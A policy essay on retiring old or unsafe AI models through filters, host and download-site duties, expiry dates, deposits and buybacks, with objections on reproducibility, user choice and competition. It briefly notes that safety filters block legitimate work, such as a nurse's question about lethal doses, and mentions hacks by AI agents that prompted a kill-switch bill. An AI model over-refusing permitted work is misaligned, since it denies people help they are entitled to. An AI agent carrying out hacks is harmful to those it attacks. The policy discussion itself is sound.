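Many users have harmless reasons for refusing a filter. It takes up memory that a home computer may not have to spare, slows down each answer and sometimes blocks legitimate work. For example, it may block a nurse who asks about lethal doses to avoid giving one. GLiGuard's small size would reduce the memory use and the delay, but not the false alarms.

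A government could require hospitals or banks to run approved filters around old models and could inspect their systems, as California did with truck owners. It could not easily do this with private individuals. A requirement to retrofit self-hosted models would therefore mostly reach organisations that already have reasons to be careful.

### Duties on hosts and download sites

Hosts already retire open-weight models for their own reasons. AWS plans to stop serving most of its remaining Llama models, DeepSeek-R1 and several Gemma 3 models on 30 March 2027, and Databricks stopped offering Llama 3.1 405B in stages between February and May 2026. Hosts would therefore be familiar with the process if a law required them to drop a particularly unsafe model after a few months' notice. They would lose some revenue, and their customers would have to switch.

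Customers could avoid such a law by moving to a host in another country or running the model themselves. A large firm might not bother to do this for an old model, but a determined criminal probably would.

A download site could remove the model or add a warning to its page with a link to a safer model. A warning would take little effort and leave legitimate users free to choose, but it would reach only people who visited the page. Removal would also affect software that fetches the model automatically.

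### When new hardware helps

Replacing hardware helps retire an old model only when no safer model fits the old machine. This is rare for home computers, which can usually run a newer model of the same size. A new computer can also run the old model, probably faster, so buying one doesn't by itself retire the old model.

Replacement makes more sense for devices such as cars, where the maker controls the software and the old computer can't run a safer version. But it is expensive, as Tesla's unfulfilled promise to Hardware 3 owners suggests, and the old device may stay in use with a new owner. No study appears to have counted how many old AI models have been retired through replacement.

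### Proposals for expiry dates, update duties and buybacks

Little has been published on retiring AI models because of their age. At launch, Microsoft gives each generally available model a retirement date, usually 18 months away, which is close to an expiry date. A downloaded model's weights are just numbers, so an expiry date would have to be built into the program that runs them, and the owner could use a different program.

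Proposals for update duties are mostly general. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any American law requiring companies to keep assessing and reducing the risks of their models should cover open-weight models. Such a law would bind developers but would not require users to install updates. So far, however, the US government's voluntary review framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence did place a duty to update on users, but nobody is known to have enforced it.

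No detailed plan for an AI buyback appears to exist. The closest idea is a deposit scheme in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper mainly about energy use. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. After the refund, the developer would no longer have money at stake, even if people used the model for another ten years.

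A government could instead refund the deposit only once the model was retired. That might encourage providers to retire hosted models on time. The developer of an open-weight model could never withdraw every copy, so it would not get the deposit back, and the deposit would amount to a tax on releasing the weights.

Other American proposals deal with emergencies rather than with replacing old models with safer ones. The Center for American Progress wants the government to be able to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in response to hacks by AI agents.

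### Objections to retiring models

Researchers need old models to check earlier results. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of those mentions, the model had a confirmed retirement date less than two years after the paper's publication or had already been retired. The work in these papers may become impossible to repeat exactly, but the figure does not measure how often attempts to repeat it have failed.

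Auditors have the same difficulty. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on keeping documents and logs do not require a model to stay available for ten years, so an auditor may have the records of a test but be unable to rerun it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that shutdowns conflict with reproducible research. Providers could largely solve this by giving approved researchers limited access, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 3, which adds very little risk when only a few researchers are repeating old tests.

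Other objections concern users' freedom to choose. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o campaign, argues that people depend on chatbots differently from how software developers depend on an API. It cites Luo and Chen, who call losing a model a form of "dispossession" that existing law and ethics do not adequately address. The argument for choice is strongest when an informed adult bears the risk alone, and weaker when a company's old model harms its customers or when the user's attachment to the model is part of the harm.

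Retirement rules could also strengthen the largest companies. If hosts had to drop old open-weight models, some customers would move to hosted models from a few big developers, and those developers could then raise prices or retire those models too. ComplexDiscovery reports that 25 companies and organisations signed a letter warning against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which have commercial interests in open models, but that doesn't make the concern wrong. A regulator could reduce the danger by testing open and hosted models in the same uses and holding both to the same safety standard, so that a developer couldn't have a free rival withdrawn merely because it was old.
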